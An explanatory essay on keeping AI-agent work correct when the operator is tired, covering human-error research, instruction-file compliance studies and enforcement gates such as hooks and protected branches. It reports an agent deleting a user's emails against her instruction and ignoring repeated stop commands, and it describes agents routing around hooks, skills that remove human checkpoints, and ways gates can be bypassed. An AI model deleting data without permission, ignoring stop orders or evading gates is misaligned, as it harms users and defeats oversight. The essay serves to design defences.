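# Keeping AI-Assisted Work Correct When the Operator Is Tired: Gates, Pre-Release Checks and Audit Ledgers

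## Why tired people miss steps they know

People who work with AI systems have duties that no software enforces. Someone who asks a language model for a program should run the tests before using it, and someone who asks for a report should open the sources it cites. These duties became harder with the arrival of agents, which are AI systems that carry out several steps by themselves and use tools such as a command line or an email account. The operator, the person who directs the agent and answers for what it produces, has to check work that arrives faster than anyone can read it. An operator can know all of these duties and still forget one on a given night.

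Several mechanisms remove the need for the operator to remember each step. A gate stops work from proceeding until a stated condition is met. A pre-release check automatically tests a text, change or action before it takes effect. An audit ledger records decisions and actions so that nobody can alter them undetected. Containment limits what an agent can reach, so that errors are easy to reverse. The case for these mechanisms rests on human factors, the study of how people perform within technical systems. Most of that research comes from cockpits, hospitals and control rooms, and a little concerns programmers.

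An operator is working alone at 1 a.m., using an agent to publish a report and deploy a change to a program that other people rely on. The operator must make sure the tests pass before the change merges into the main code, check that every source cited in the report exists, keep passwords from leaving the machine, make a backup before deleting anything, and record each decision. None of this is difficult, and the operator has done it all many times.

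### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The vocabulary for human error comes largely from the British psychologist James Reason (1938–2025). *James Reason*, by Pidgeon, Lieven and colleagues, calls his influence on safety practice transformational. In his chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason sorts errors by what the person intended. An error is a slip or a lapse if the plan was sound but the action went wrong, and a mistake if the action went as planned but the plan was wrong. *What do family physicians consider an error?* summarises Reason's usage of the first two terms, in which slips show in observable actions and come from failures of attention, while lapses happen inside the head and come from failures of memory. In Reason's medical examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams for 0.5 makes a slip, a nurse who gives a dose late has a lapse, and a physician who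 adjusts a dose with the wrong formula makes a mistake.

A violation is a departure from a rule that the person knows about. A teaching study, *Integrating patient safety education into early medical education*, uses the case of a surgeon who, against the charge nurse's wishes, hurries the team past the pause for final checks. According to the surgical review *Fallibility, performance, patient safety and teamwork*, violations are very common in every safety-critical industry, and almost all are well intended.

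A tired operator can fail to test a change in several ways. They may run the tests in the wrong folder and so test last week's version, or stop to answer a question from the agent and forget to run them. They may also run tests that do not cover the changed code, believing that they do, or merge without testing because they want to go to bed. These errors need different treatment, a point that Reason (1995), in *Understanding adverse events*, put at the centre of risk management. Training can cure a mistake that comes from missing knowledge, such as choosing the wrong tests, but it does little for a lapse, such as forgetting to run tests the operator knows are required. A gate that requires a passing test run will stop operators who forget or skip the tests, but it will accept a passing run of the wrong tests.

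Leaving out a step is the most common error. Reason explains that to perform an action at the right time, a person has to plan it, remember the intention, carry it out, and check afterwards that it happened. An omission can begin at any of these stages. He adds that fatigue makes an error more likely but is neither necessary nor sufficient for one. The operator's five duties would therefore need some protection even when the operator is rested.

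### Remembering to do something later

Prospective memory is memory for things a person intends to do. It fails when someone walks past the postbox with the letter they meant to send still in their pocket. Much of the evidence on how it fails in experts comes from aviation.

On 31 August 1988 the crew of a Boeing 727 were running through their checklists in a long taxi queue at Dallas-Fort Worth when the controller unexpectedly moved them to the front. Thirty seconds later he cleared them for take-off. When the flight engineer read out the item for the wing flaps, the first officer gave the usual reply for correctly set flaps, but nobody had set them. The alarm that should have warned them had a mechanical fault. The aircraft stalled just after leaving the runway, and 14 people died. *Prospective Memory in Aviation and Everyday Settings* (Dismukes, 2007) counts 27 major US airline accidents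 between 1987 and 2001 in which crew error played a part. The omission of a routine step was central to five of them. The pilots had performed the step thousands of times. In all five cases the other pilot failed to notice the omission, and the checklist did not reveal it.

Long practice protects people less than one would expect, because habits depend on cues. An experienced pilot lowers the landing gear when something in the situation triggers the action, without forming a separate intention to do it. Dismukes describes an airline captain who landed his private aeroplane with the wheels up. He had always lowered them when the runway passed under his wing, but that day he flew a straight approach and never got that cue. Agents probably remove cues in much the same way. A person who writes a report by hand has to open a source to cite it, and so checks it while writing. When an agent supplies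 the finished citation, nothing in the work prompts the operator to open the source.

Interruptions are a second route to the same failure. Dismukes and his colleague Rahul Dodhia had people answer blocks of questions of the kind found in university entrance tests. Five of the 20 blocks broke off abruptly when a different block appeared, and the participants knew that they should go back to the unfinished one afterwards by pressing a key. They did so 48% of the time. Asked later, they could describe the instruction correctly, which makes these lapses in the strict sense. The researchers then varied the timing:

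| Condition | Share of interrupted blocks resumed |
|---|---|
| No help | 48% |
| Four-second reminder as the interruption began | 65% |
| Four-second blank screen as the interruption began | 65% |
| Pause of 8 to 12 seconds after the interruption | 88% |

In a second experiment, the words "End of interruption" raised the rate of remembering from 52% to 88%. A laboratory quiz has low stakes, so the 48% rate of forgetting is not a reliable estimate of how often programmers forget their tests. The differences between conditions are more likely to apply to other work. An explicit reminder at the start did no better than an empty screen, and the large gains came from a pause or a signal when the task was due. An agent session tends to have neither, because the agent finishes one step and presents the next question, which is close to the condition in which people forgot most.

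Choosing a cue in advance solves only part of the problem, at best. Dismukes also reports a diary study in which eight people recorded everyday intentions. They had picked a specific cue for 22 of them, came across it in 14 cases, and remembered what they had meant to do in 8. The sample is tiny, and the participants were psychologists interested in the subject, who might have been expected to do well.

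### Watching for something rare

For some of the five duties, the operator must notice an event as well as remember a step. Nearly every command an agent proposes is harmless, but occasionally one would send a password to an outside server.

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in a shift. His volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. Sessions lasted up to two hours, but detection had already worsened after the first half hour, a decline known as the vigilance decrement. The review *Sleep Deprivation and Vigilant Attention* reports that lack of sleep steepens this decline, slows responses and causes more lapses of over half a second.

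People also miss things more often when those things are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in 2005 that people searching artificial images for a target missed it several times as often when it appeared in 1% of the images as when it appeared in 50%. People who keep finding nothing stop looking sooner. Dismukes describes a similar pattern in a flight simulator study, where pilots looked out of the window much more once other aircraft began to appear on possible collision courses, then went back to looking out almost as little as before within minutes of the last one.

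An agent that proposes a dangerous command once in a thousand steps is safer than one that does so once in ten, but its operator is more likely to miss the dangerous command when it appears. A long run of approval requests also causes approval fatigue, in which people keep clicking without reading. Unlike Mackworth's volunteers, who had nothing else to do, a pilot or an operator must interrupt other work to look, so the task requires prospective memory as well as attention.

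### When the machine is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong, or to overlook a problem because the system has not flagged it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured both effects in 120 people who worked through simulated prescribing cases. Some cases had no software support, some had correct alerts, and some had deliberately incorrect alerts.

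| Software support | Missed a prescribing error | Rejected a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts helped a great deal. But when the software gave no alert for a real error, people missed it in 78% of cases, compared with 49% when they had no software. They had looked less carefully because they were relying on the software. The exact figures are specific to these cases and participants, and the experiment did not involve tired people. The direction of the effect still matters to anyone adding a check to a workflow, because a check improves results where it works but can make people do worse than they would unaided where it fails.

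The best-known account of the problem is the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the parts of a job that they understand and leave a person to supervise and to take over when the automation fails. Because the person then does little of the routine work, their skills and their running knowledge of the system's state fade, which leaves them poorly prepared to take over. Bainbridge had industrial control rooms and aircraft in mind. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". The evidence they cite includes research on experienced developers who took an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct once it had passed its tests.

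Their paper is a position paper, and the evidence on agents is newer and more limited than the evidence on autopilots. Some of it is personal testimony. In *We should be more tired than the model*, Boykis describes finishing sessions with a coding agent in a kind of brain fog, with the outward signs of having written code but without having done the thinking. Her remedies include writing the first version herself and spending twenty minutes on a problem before turning to the agent. These may well preserve skill, but they also require more effort from the operator, which is hard to summon at 1 a.m.

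### Evidence from people who had not slept

Stepan, Fenn and Altmann (2018), in *Effects of sleep deprivation on procedural errors*, tested 234 people on a task that, like the operator's, involved following steps in a fixed order and finding their place again after interruptions. Everyone did the task in the evening, then about half went home to sleep while the rest stayed awake in the laboratory. The next morning, roughly 15% of the sleepless group failed an accuracy standard they had all met the night before, compared with 1% of those who had slept, according to the university's account, *Sleep research uncovers dire consequences to deprivation* (MSUToday, 2018). Sleepless participants who could still do the task made memory errors more often the longer they worked. Stepan and her co-authors leave open whether the people who failed had lost the ability or the willingness to be accurate.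 If some had lost the willingness, then some of what looks like a lapse at the end of a long night may be closer to what Reason calls a violation.

In a later study by the same group, 77 of the 138 participants went without sleep (HealthDay, 2019). According to Neuroscience News' *Science underestimated dangerous effects of sleep deprivation*, the error rate just after an interruption was 15% in the evening and about 30% in the sleepless group the next morning, while rested participants scored about the same as the night before. Both experiments tested the effect of a whole night without sleep, using an artificial task. An operator who got up at 7 a.m. has been awake for 18 hours at 1 a.m., so the effect on that operator is probably smaller.

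Researchers have studied programmers less. In *Need for Sleep* (2018), Fucci, Scanniello and colleagues recruited 45 final-year computing students at an Italian university, 23 of whom agreed to stay up all night. At nine in the morning, both groups had 90 minutes to write a small program that turns English into Pig Latin. The researchers scored the programs with 13 hidden checks. Students who had slept passed an average of 28.6% of the checks, compared with 14.4% for those who had stayed up.

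The halving is statistically solid, but several things limit what we can conclude from it. The students chose their own group, since the university could not order anyone to miss a night's sleep. On a reaction test, eight of the 23 students in the sleepless group showed no consistent sign of having missed sleep. The 14.4% figure excludes them; with all 23 included, it is 15.1%. The students were novices working on a single exercise, and even the rested ones failed most of the checks. Fucci and colleagues also describe the sleepless students' code as about 50% more likely to miss the specification, but in their own data the share of failed checks rose from 71% to 86%, an increase of about a fifth.

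The researchers also took a measurement more relevant to skipped steps. They had taught the students to write each test before the code it tests, which takes discipline, and software recorded how closely each student followed this practice. The rested group followed it in 45% of its activities and the sleepless group in 25%, but individuals varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant after correction for testing three hypotheses. The experiment is good evidence that sleepless novices write worse programs, but only suggestive evidence that they abandon procedure.

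Records from real projects avoid the artificial setting but have other problems. Eyolfson, Tan and Lam, in *Correlations between Bugginess and Time-Based Commit Characteristics*, examined the histories of three large open-source programs: the Linux kernel, the database PostgreSQL and the display server Xorg. A commit is a change that a developer saves to the shared history. The researchers searched for commits with the word "fix" in their description, traced the repaired lines back to the commit that introduced them, and counted that commit as buggy.

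| Project | Buggy, all commits | Buggy, midnight to 4 a.m. | Buggy, 8 a.m. to noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 25.6% | 29.4% | 22.6% |
| PostgreSQL | 24.3% | 26.5% | 19.8% |
| Xorg server | 20.3% | 24.1% | 18.0% |

Late-night commits were modestly worse than average in all three projects, by two to four percentage points. Nobody recorded how long the developers had been awake. Some may work nights by habit, and people may save a different kind of work for late at night. The time stamp shows only when the work ended, and in PostgreSQL it often comes from a colleague who approved the change, not from its author. Eyolfson and colleagues present the result as a correlation and do not suggest a cause. The result is a reason to check a 1 a.m. change more carefully, but it does not measure how tiredness affects one person.

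### Five duties, one memory

None of these studies measured how often a tired person directing an agent skips a check they know about, but arithmetic with assumed rates shows why small lapses add up. If an operator has a 98% chance of remembering each of the five duties, and forgetting one doesn't affect the others, they would complete all five on 90% of nights (0.98⁵). At 90% per duty, they would do so on only 59% of nights (0.9⁵). Over twenty nights, the operator would miss at least one duty on about two nights at the 98% rate and about eight at the 90% rate.

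The assumption of independence is surely wrong, because tiredness affects all five duties at once. If lapses tend to fall on the same nights, all five duties get done on more than 59% of nights, though never more than 90%, and the remaining nights have more lapses each. Those failures are worse, because a night without a backup is more likely to be a night without tests too.

The result improves if the operator becomes more reliable or has fewer duties to remember. If mechanisms that always worked handled four of the five duties, an operator who is 90% reliable on each duty would complete the set on 90% of nights, without trying harder or being any less tired or forgetful. Real mechanisms fail too, so the gain will be smaller.

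Research on how scientists handle data reaches the same conclusion. *Opening the black box of article retractions* found that inattention was the cause researchers reported most often for their errors, and it calls for safeguards that work even when the analyst is inattentive. Eyolfson and colleagues suggest that programming tools might warn developers about the perils of late-night commits, but such a warning works only if a tired person reads it and acts on it. A server that blocks the merge until the tests have passed doesn't depend on the operator's attention. Any mechanism should therefore be judged by whether the duty still gets done when the operator contributes nothing.

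## Written rules, checklists and reminders

After forgetting a step, most people first try writing it down. An operator who merged an untested change last week might tape a list of the five duties to the monitor. They might also add a line to the agent's instruction file, a text file of standing rules that the agent reads at the start of each session. Both remedies take almost no effort, but they work only if the operator or the language model acts on the rule at the right moment.

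### Surgical checklists

Hospitals have tried checklists on a large scale. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, from the patient's identity to the count of sponges. The team confirms them aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the operating room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) describes its introduction at eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Deaths fell by almost half and complications by more than a third.

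Hospitals around the world then adopted the list. Ontario's health ministry made hospitals report publicly how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals and found almost no change.

| | Eight hospitals, before | Eight hospitals, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
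|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients or procedures | 3,733 | 3,955 | 109,341 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither Ontario difference was statistically significant. The results are consistent with a fall of up to a fifth in the odds of death, but not with a fall close to the halving seen in 2009.

One explanation is that Ontario's teams filled in the form without doing the work. Almost all of the large community hospitals self-reported 99% or 100% compliance. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* draws on an editorial by Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, that accompanied the Ontario study. In the 2009 study of the pilot hospitals, researchers recorded whether teams took six particular safety steps. Teams took all six for 34.2% of patients before the checklist and for 56.7% afterwards.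 The two measures differ, but the pilot hospitals' results make Ontario's near-perfect compliance hard to believe.

The pilot and Ontario hospitals also introduced the checklist differently. Each pilot hospital had a local leader, training, a visit from the main researchers, and information about where its practice fell short. Urbach and colleagues point out that other studies matched the 2009 gains only when they included team training or a wider safety system, and that people may perform a checklist less well when it is compulsory. Merely having a training programme cannot fully explain the difference, though, because 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals also ran an educational programme or something similar. Patient Safety Solutions' *What’s New in the Patient Safety World* describes a debate over whether the checklist or the change in culture around it produced the original improvement.

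Differences between the patients may explain some of the contrast. About 61% of the Ontario procedures were day cases, against roughly 10% in the eight hospitals, so there was less harm to prevent. But deaths did not fall significantly among Ontario's emergency patients either. Both studies compared outcomes before and after, without a control group, so other changes at the eight hospitals could have contributed to the gains there. In the four pilot hospitals in rich countries, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which was not significant on its own.

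Other before-and-after studies published between these two also gave mixed results. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American programme of team training and coaching in which infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5% but deaths barely changed. A British study of orthopaedic surgery found small falls in deaths and complications, neither significant.

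On an operating team, one person reads each item aloud and waits for another to answer. An operator working alone at 1 a.m. has to remember to open the list, which is itself a prospective memory task, and can tick an item without looking, much as the first officer at Dallas gave the usual reply about the flaps. A reminder that appears when the task is due should do better than a list on the wall, since the interruption experiments found their large gains with reminders of that kind. The operator can still dismiss it without doing the task.

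### How a rule reaches a model

A language model generates text from its input, called the context. When a session starts, the software around the model, known as the harness, copies the instruction file into the context. The user's requests, the files the agent opens and the results of its commands also go into the context. The model generates each step from the whole context, so a rule in the file makes the model more likely to follow it. But nothing in this process checks the finished step against the rule or stops a step that breaks it.

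Instruction files influence what agents do but do not bind them. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier tests in which agents used tools named in an instruction file far more often than tools it left out. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Yang, He and Zhou on open-source projects whose rules required agents to refuse to contribute. None of the four models tested ever complied, even when the prompt included the rule's exact text.

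### How often coding agents follow the file

Voria and colleagues published the most detailed measurement in November 2026. Across 268 public code repositories, they matched 621 versions of instruction files with 6,541 commits that agents made while those versions were in effect. The median file had 638 words, and the longest had more than 16,000.

A language model picked out 14,902 candidate instructions. The researchers kept the 6,552 that it classed as explicit, concrete enough to act on, and checkable from the files that a commit changes. For each instruction, another model wrote ten candidate scripts to test for compliance and ten pairs of invented commits, with one commit in each pair obeying the instruction and the other breaking it. A script qualified if it judged at least two pairs correctly and a second script, written independently, largely agreed with it. This produced working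 scripts for 4,123 instructions. The researchers then ran each script on the real commits that touched the relevant type of file, and 2,053 instructions had at least one such commit.

On average, agents complied with an instruction in 59.8% of the commits where it applied. The mean was 66.0% for GitHub Copilot, 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for OpenAI Codex. This ranking is weak evidence about the agents themselves, because their instruction files contained different instructions. Copilot's lead over Codex was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded instructions with fewer than three relevant commits.

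The average doesn't show that agents mostly followed an instruction either always or never. For 54.4% of instructions, they complied in every commit checked, for 37.3% in none, and for only 8.3% in some. Thin data explains part of this, since the median instruction had three relevant commits and about a quarter had just one. But even among instructions with at least five, agents followed 86.2% either always or never. An operator who sees an agent follow some rules can therefore infer little about whether it will follow another.

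The 37.3% figure is less reliable than it looks. One of the researchers read 94 of the accepted scripts and found that 67 (71.3%) tested what the instruction asked for. The most common fault was to treat an example in the file, such as a particular file name, as a literal requirement. A script with that fault would fail commit after commit, making it look as if agents always ignored the rule. Other scripts erred in the opposite direction and reported compliance when they found nothing to check. Voria and colleagues call their non-compliance figure a lower bound, but concede that they can't tell which bias is larger. They also couldn't see what the agents would have done without the instruction, so some of the compliance may be default behavior.

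The calculation left out many of the duties that worry a tired operator, such as running the tests, making a backup, or running the linter, a program that looks for common faults in code. Instructions to do these things are clear, but the changed files don't show whether the agent followed them. Instructions about building and running software made up 8.8% of the explicit and concrete instructions, but only 2.9% of those that also left a trace.

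### Direct and conditional wording

Agents might follow some rules and ignore others because of how the rules are worded. Tsuchida and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with 86 programming tasks from ten repositories that already had instruction files. At the end of each file they added one rule requiring a certain comment under the first line of every Python function the agent added or changed. They wrote the rule in four ways: as a direct instruction, as the same instruction with a reason, as a condition beginning with "if", and as a prohibition beginning with "never". They ran each task three times with each wording and counted a session as compliant only if every function had the comment.

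| Model | Direct | With a reason | Conditional | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

All four sentences impose the same duty, but in the three models where wording made a significant difference, the conditional version did worse than both the direct version and the one that gave a reason. The paper suggests that "if you add or modify a function" makes the model first judge whether its action meets the condition, which gives it an extra chance to overlook the rule. The experiment tested only one rule, with one sentence for each style, so the particular sentences may account for some of the gap. Qwen3-Coder-Next almost ignored the rule under every wording, and gpt-oss-120b followed it in only about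 a fifth of sessions even with the most effective wording. Both ran in a different harness from the Claude models, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the harness from that of the model.

For the operator, "make a backup before every deletion" is probably a better rule than "if you delete files, make a backup first". The low scores for prohibitions also matter, because people often write safety rules as prohibitions, such as "never commit a password". Rewording is easy and worth doing, but its benefit is limited. Even with the best wording and the best of the four models, at least one function lacked its comment in about one session in five. Earlier research cited by Tsuchida and colleagues found no effect from the file's length, its structure, or the rule's position in it.

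### Rules that vanish from a long session

A model can also lose a rule that it has been following. Its context has a fixed maximum size, between 200,000 and 2 million tokens (words or parts of words) for most current models, according to an O'Reilly article on recovering lost context. When a long session fills the context, the harness drops the oldest messages or replaces them with a summary, a process called compaction. If the summary omits a rule, the rule no longer influences what the model does next. The agent gets no notice of the loss and continues working.

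A developer was working through a seven-step plan with Copilot when it jumped from step two to step four. When this happens, according to the developer's article, the conversation history usually shows that the tool has just summarised the earlier messages, a process called compaction. Compaction generally spares the system prompt, the instructions that the harness supplies at the start of every session, so a standing rule is safer there than in a chat message. The developer then kept the plan and a record of progress in files, and began every session with an order to reread them after any compaction. More than a hundred sessions ran this way in one day, and those that hit compaction recovered. The remedy still relies on a written rule, the order to reread the files, and the evidence for it is one person's experience with one project.

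In a widely reported case from February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, used an agent called OpenClaw to manage her email. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that she had tried it safely for weeks on a test inbox before pointing it at her real one. In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue says she told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and to take no action until she said so. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and by her account the instruction disappeared.

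The agent started deleting emails. Willison describes screenshots in which Yue asked at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, then told it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 while it kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer to kill the processes. Goldman says the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the agent mentioned hundreds of emails in its own message afterwards.

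The cause remains uncertain. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, when Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This is weak evidence against the explanation that the agent had lost the rule, because Yue had just restated the instruction in her question, and a model can produce a confession from the question alone. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* adds another possibility. Yue had earlier deleted every line she could find in the agent's files that told it to be proactive, and she wondered whether she had missed one.

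On either account, the agent had full power to delete throughout, and the only safeguard was an instruction in its context. Her messages telling it to stop were also only instructions. Weeks of good behaviour on a small inbox had shown that the rule worked while it was in the context, but not what would happen once the context overflowed. The agent proposed writing the rule into a file named MEMORY.md, which would make it easier to find again but no more binding. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) takes the case as a sign that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary.

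### Text that cancels other text

An agent can also break a rule that is still in its context by following a conflicting instruction there. Many agents load skills, reusable packages of instructions for a type of task, often written by strangers. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, examined 1.53 million skills and estimate that about one in seventeen contains a line that loosens human oversight, such as an order to proceed without asking the user or to commit code with the automatic checks switched off. In the sample they labelled by hand, 70.1% of such lines applied unconditionally. Most are there for convenience and have no malicious purpose.

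An operator who has written "ask me before you publish" may load a release skill that includes an instruction to publish without confirmation. The model then has two contradictory instructions, and nothing guarantees which one it will follow. Sanko and Tian distinguish checkpoints that the harness enforces from those that exist only as instructions. A skill can remove a checkpoint that exists only as an instruction, but if the harness enforces the checkpoint, the skill can only steer the agent towards a workaround, such as an option that forces a command through.

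### Which duties should stay in words

Some duties, such as "Cite a source only for what it supports" and "tell me if the request seems to rest on a misunderstanding", need judgement and have no condition that a program could test. An instruction file is a sensible place for these duties and for an explanation of what the project is for. If software could check a duty, the results on compliance are a reason not to leave it in the instruction file.

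Voria and colleagues provide a rough guide to which duties those are. Their scripts cover rules such as a naming convention, where a program can compare the names in a changed file with the required pattern. The table shows how often they obtained an accepted script for each type of instruction, and how often agents complied when compliance could be evaluated.

| Type of instruction | Turned into a script | Mean compliance |
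|---|---|---|
| Configuration and environment | 75.6% | 56.3% |
| Architecture | 72.5% | 38.2% |
| Build and run | 68.8% | 69.9% |
| Testing | 67.5% | 49.2% |
| Documentation | 62.3% | 60.2% |
| Implementation details | 61.2% | 63.6% |
| Development process | 58.8% | 34.0% |

Rules about architecture and testing look like good candidates for automatic checks, because scripts could often check them and agents often broke them. But the architecture figure rests on only 40 instructions, and the development process figure on 50. Security rules were harder, and 48.5% of them got an accepted script. The percentages also describe what a small model could write automatically. About three in ten accepted scripts were wrong, so a person should read any such script before it can block work.

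Voria and colleagues tentatively suggest moving workflow rules, such as how to format a commit or which branch to use, out of prose and into the project's tools, for instance into a hook, a script that runs automatically at a fixed moment. This also solves the problem of rules that leave no trace in the changed files when followed. Those files don't show whether an agent ran the tests, but a tool that runs the tests itself has the result.

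## Gates that block an action until a condition is met

A microwave oven stops heating when someone opens its door, so nobody has to remember to switch it off first. Engineers call this an interlock, a mechanism that makes one action impossible until another has happened. From the 1960s, the Japanese engineer Shigeo Shingo promoted a similar idea in factories called mistake-proofing, which means arranging a job so that workers either can't skip a step or notice at once that they have. Donald Norman, who writes about the design of everyday objects, uses the term forcing function for a constraint that blocks the next step until the current one is complete. Many cash machines return the card before paying out, because people who get their money first tend to forget the card. *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (Meiklejohn, 2026) contrasts a sign giving a parking garage's height limit with a steel bar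 hung at that height, which stops drivers who ignore the sign.

A software gate can block a command, a merge or a payment as firmly as a steel bar, but it is easier to disable or put in the wrong place.

### How a hook stops a command

A language model cannot run a command by itself. It generates text that names a tool and the input for that tool, and the harness then does the work. A hook can run between those two moments. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, illustrates the sequence with a hook against mass deletion:

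1. The agent proposes the command `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation.
2. The harness checks whether any hook applies to this tool and this kind of command.
3. It starts the hook's script and passes it the tool's name, the exact command and other details of the session.
4. The script finds `rm -rf` in the command and returns "deny" with a reason.
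5. The harness cancels the command and passes the reason back to the agent.

The model doesn't decide whether an action is blocked, so the gate still works after compaction has removed a rule from the context. The reason given for a block is also useful because the agent can act on it. For example, if the operator is supposed to make a backup before deleting anything, a script could check for a backup less than an hour old and, if there is none, block the deletion with the message "No recent backup. Run the backup script first." The agent will probably then run the backup script and try again, so the backup gets made even though the operator never thought of it.

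If a command passes a script's check, the script exits without output, and the command still goes through the harness's usual permission rules. If several hooks apply, Anthropic's harness runs all of them to completion and applies the most restrictive result. A hook that logs every command therefore also logs commands that another hook blocks.

The weak point is the script's test. A script that searches for `rm -rf` will miss `rm -fr`, which does exactly the same thing. Anthropic's guide also has a short example that blocks any command containing "drop table", an instruction that deletes a table from a database. The search is case-sensitive and programmers usually write the instruction in capitals, so the example would let most real cases through. An agent could also delete the files from inside a small Python program, even without meaning to evade the gate, because it may simply try another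 method after a refusal. For this reason, OpenAI's *Hooks*, as it stood in May 2026, called hooks for the company's agent Codex "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary". Hooks that inspect commands are good at catching the usual form of an accident, but they can't guarantee that an action never happens.

### A gate for the merge

A merge is easier to guard than a deletion, because every change has to enter the main code at the same place. Suppose the agent has finished a change on a branch, a separate line of work, and has pushed it, which means uploading it to the server that holds the shared code. It then opens a pull request, which asks to merge the branch into the main code. The operator's duty is to make sure the tests have passed. A gate that takes over this duty could work like this:

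```
when someone asks to merge commit C into main:
    result = the test server's latest result for commit C
    if there is no finished result:
        block, "No finished test run for this exact commit"
    if result is not "passed":
        block, "The tests failed or did not run"
    allow

if the gate itself crashes or gets no answer:
    block, "The gate is not working"
```

The operator doesn't have to write this gate, because code hosting services provide one. GitHub calls it a protected branch. The owner lists the required status checks, which are results that a test server reports for each commit, and GitHub blocks the merge until they all pass. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, the feature is available for public projects on the free plan, but private projects need a paid plan.

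Every line of the pseudocode can go wrong in practice, usually through a default setting that somebody chose for a good reason.

### On the operator's machine or on a server

Git, the program most developers use to track changes, can run hooks on the developer's own computer. A pre-commit hook runs before each commit and can abort it, but the `--no-verify` option skips the hook. Git also doesn't copy these hooks when someone clones a project (downloads a full copy of it), so an agent that starts each task in a fresh clone starts without the gate. The Git handbook recommends enforcing policies on the server.

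This gap is deliberate. Atlassian's *Apply client side hook restrictions automatically while cloning the repositories* explains that if hooks installed themselves, any cloned project would have full control of the user's machine. Codex has a similar safeguard. In May 2026 it skipped any new or changed hook until the user had reviewed and trusted it, so an operator who repaired a hook late at night and ignored the warning at the next start would have had no gate.

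A hook on the server avoids these problems. If Git's pre-receive hook fails, the server rejects the whole push, and the sender has no option to turn the hook off. A local hook is still worth having because it can report a fault in seconds instead of after a full run on the test server, but the gate should not depend on it.

An operator may still be able to bypass a gate that runs on a server. By default, GitHub's rules for a protected branch do not apply to the project's administrators, so they don't bind a person working alone, who is the administrator. A separate setting extends the rules to administrators. Also by default, any person or program with permission to change the code can set the result of any check, so an agent using the operator's login could report its own tests as passed. The owner can prevent this by naming the one application whose results count.

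### Testing the change that will take effect

A developer's working copy is the set of files on their disk, including uncommitted edits. If an operator fixes the last failing test at 1 a.m., sees everything pass, and pushes without committing the fix, the push contains the older, broken version. A local hook that tests the working copy will miss the problem too. Git gives a pre-push hook the identifiers of the commits being pushed, so the hook can check out those commits and test them instead.

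GitHub accepts only test results for the latest commit on the branch. A change can still pass alone but fail when combined with a colleague's recently merged work, so GitHub's strict setting requires the branch to include the current main code before it can merge. The looser setting saves test runs, but the tests may fail after the merge. Human approvals can also become outdated, and GitHub can cancel an approval when the change no longer matches what the reviewer saw. Guarded commits, a research proposal, address the same gap between an approval and the resulting action.

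A check that never ran is harder to handle. GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* describes three situations with different results:

| Why the test did not run | Result GitHub records | Merge |
|---|---|---|
| A filter on files, branches or commit messages skipped the whole workflow | Pending | Blocked |
| A condition in the workflow skipped the job | Success | Allowed |
| The job depends on an earlier job, which failed | Skipped | May go through |

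The last row is the most dangerous. If an earlier job in a chain fails, GitHub skips the final job and may let the change merge, even when the final job is required. An operator might reasonably require only that job, assuming it can't succeed unless the earlier ones did. GitHub's remedy is an extra instruction that makes the final job run regardless, so it can report the failure. CircleCI, a company that runs tests for other developers, had planned to report skipped jobs as successes. It announced in *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration* that it would instead report nothing for them, so a required check has to run before the change can merge.

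### When the check itself breaks

Scripts crash, and test servers go offline. A gate that fails closed blocks the action when the check breaks or gives no answer, while one that fails open lets the action through. Coding agents differ on this, as the documentation from Anthropic and from GitHub, which makes Copilot, showed in November 2026:

| Hook that runs before a tool call | If the check crashes | If the check takes too long |
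|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, default | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Claude Code, set to block on failure | Blocked | Blocked |
| Copilot, script on the machine | Blocked | Goes ahead |
| Copilot, check by a web service | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

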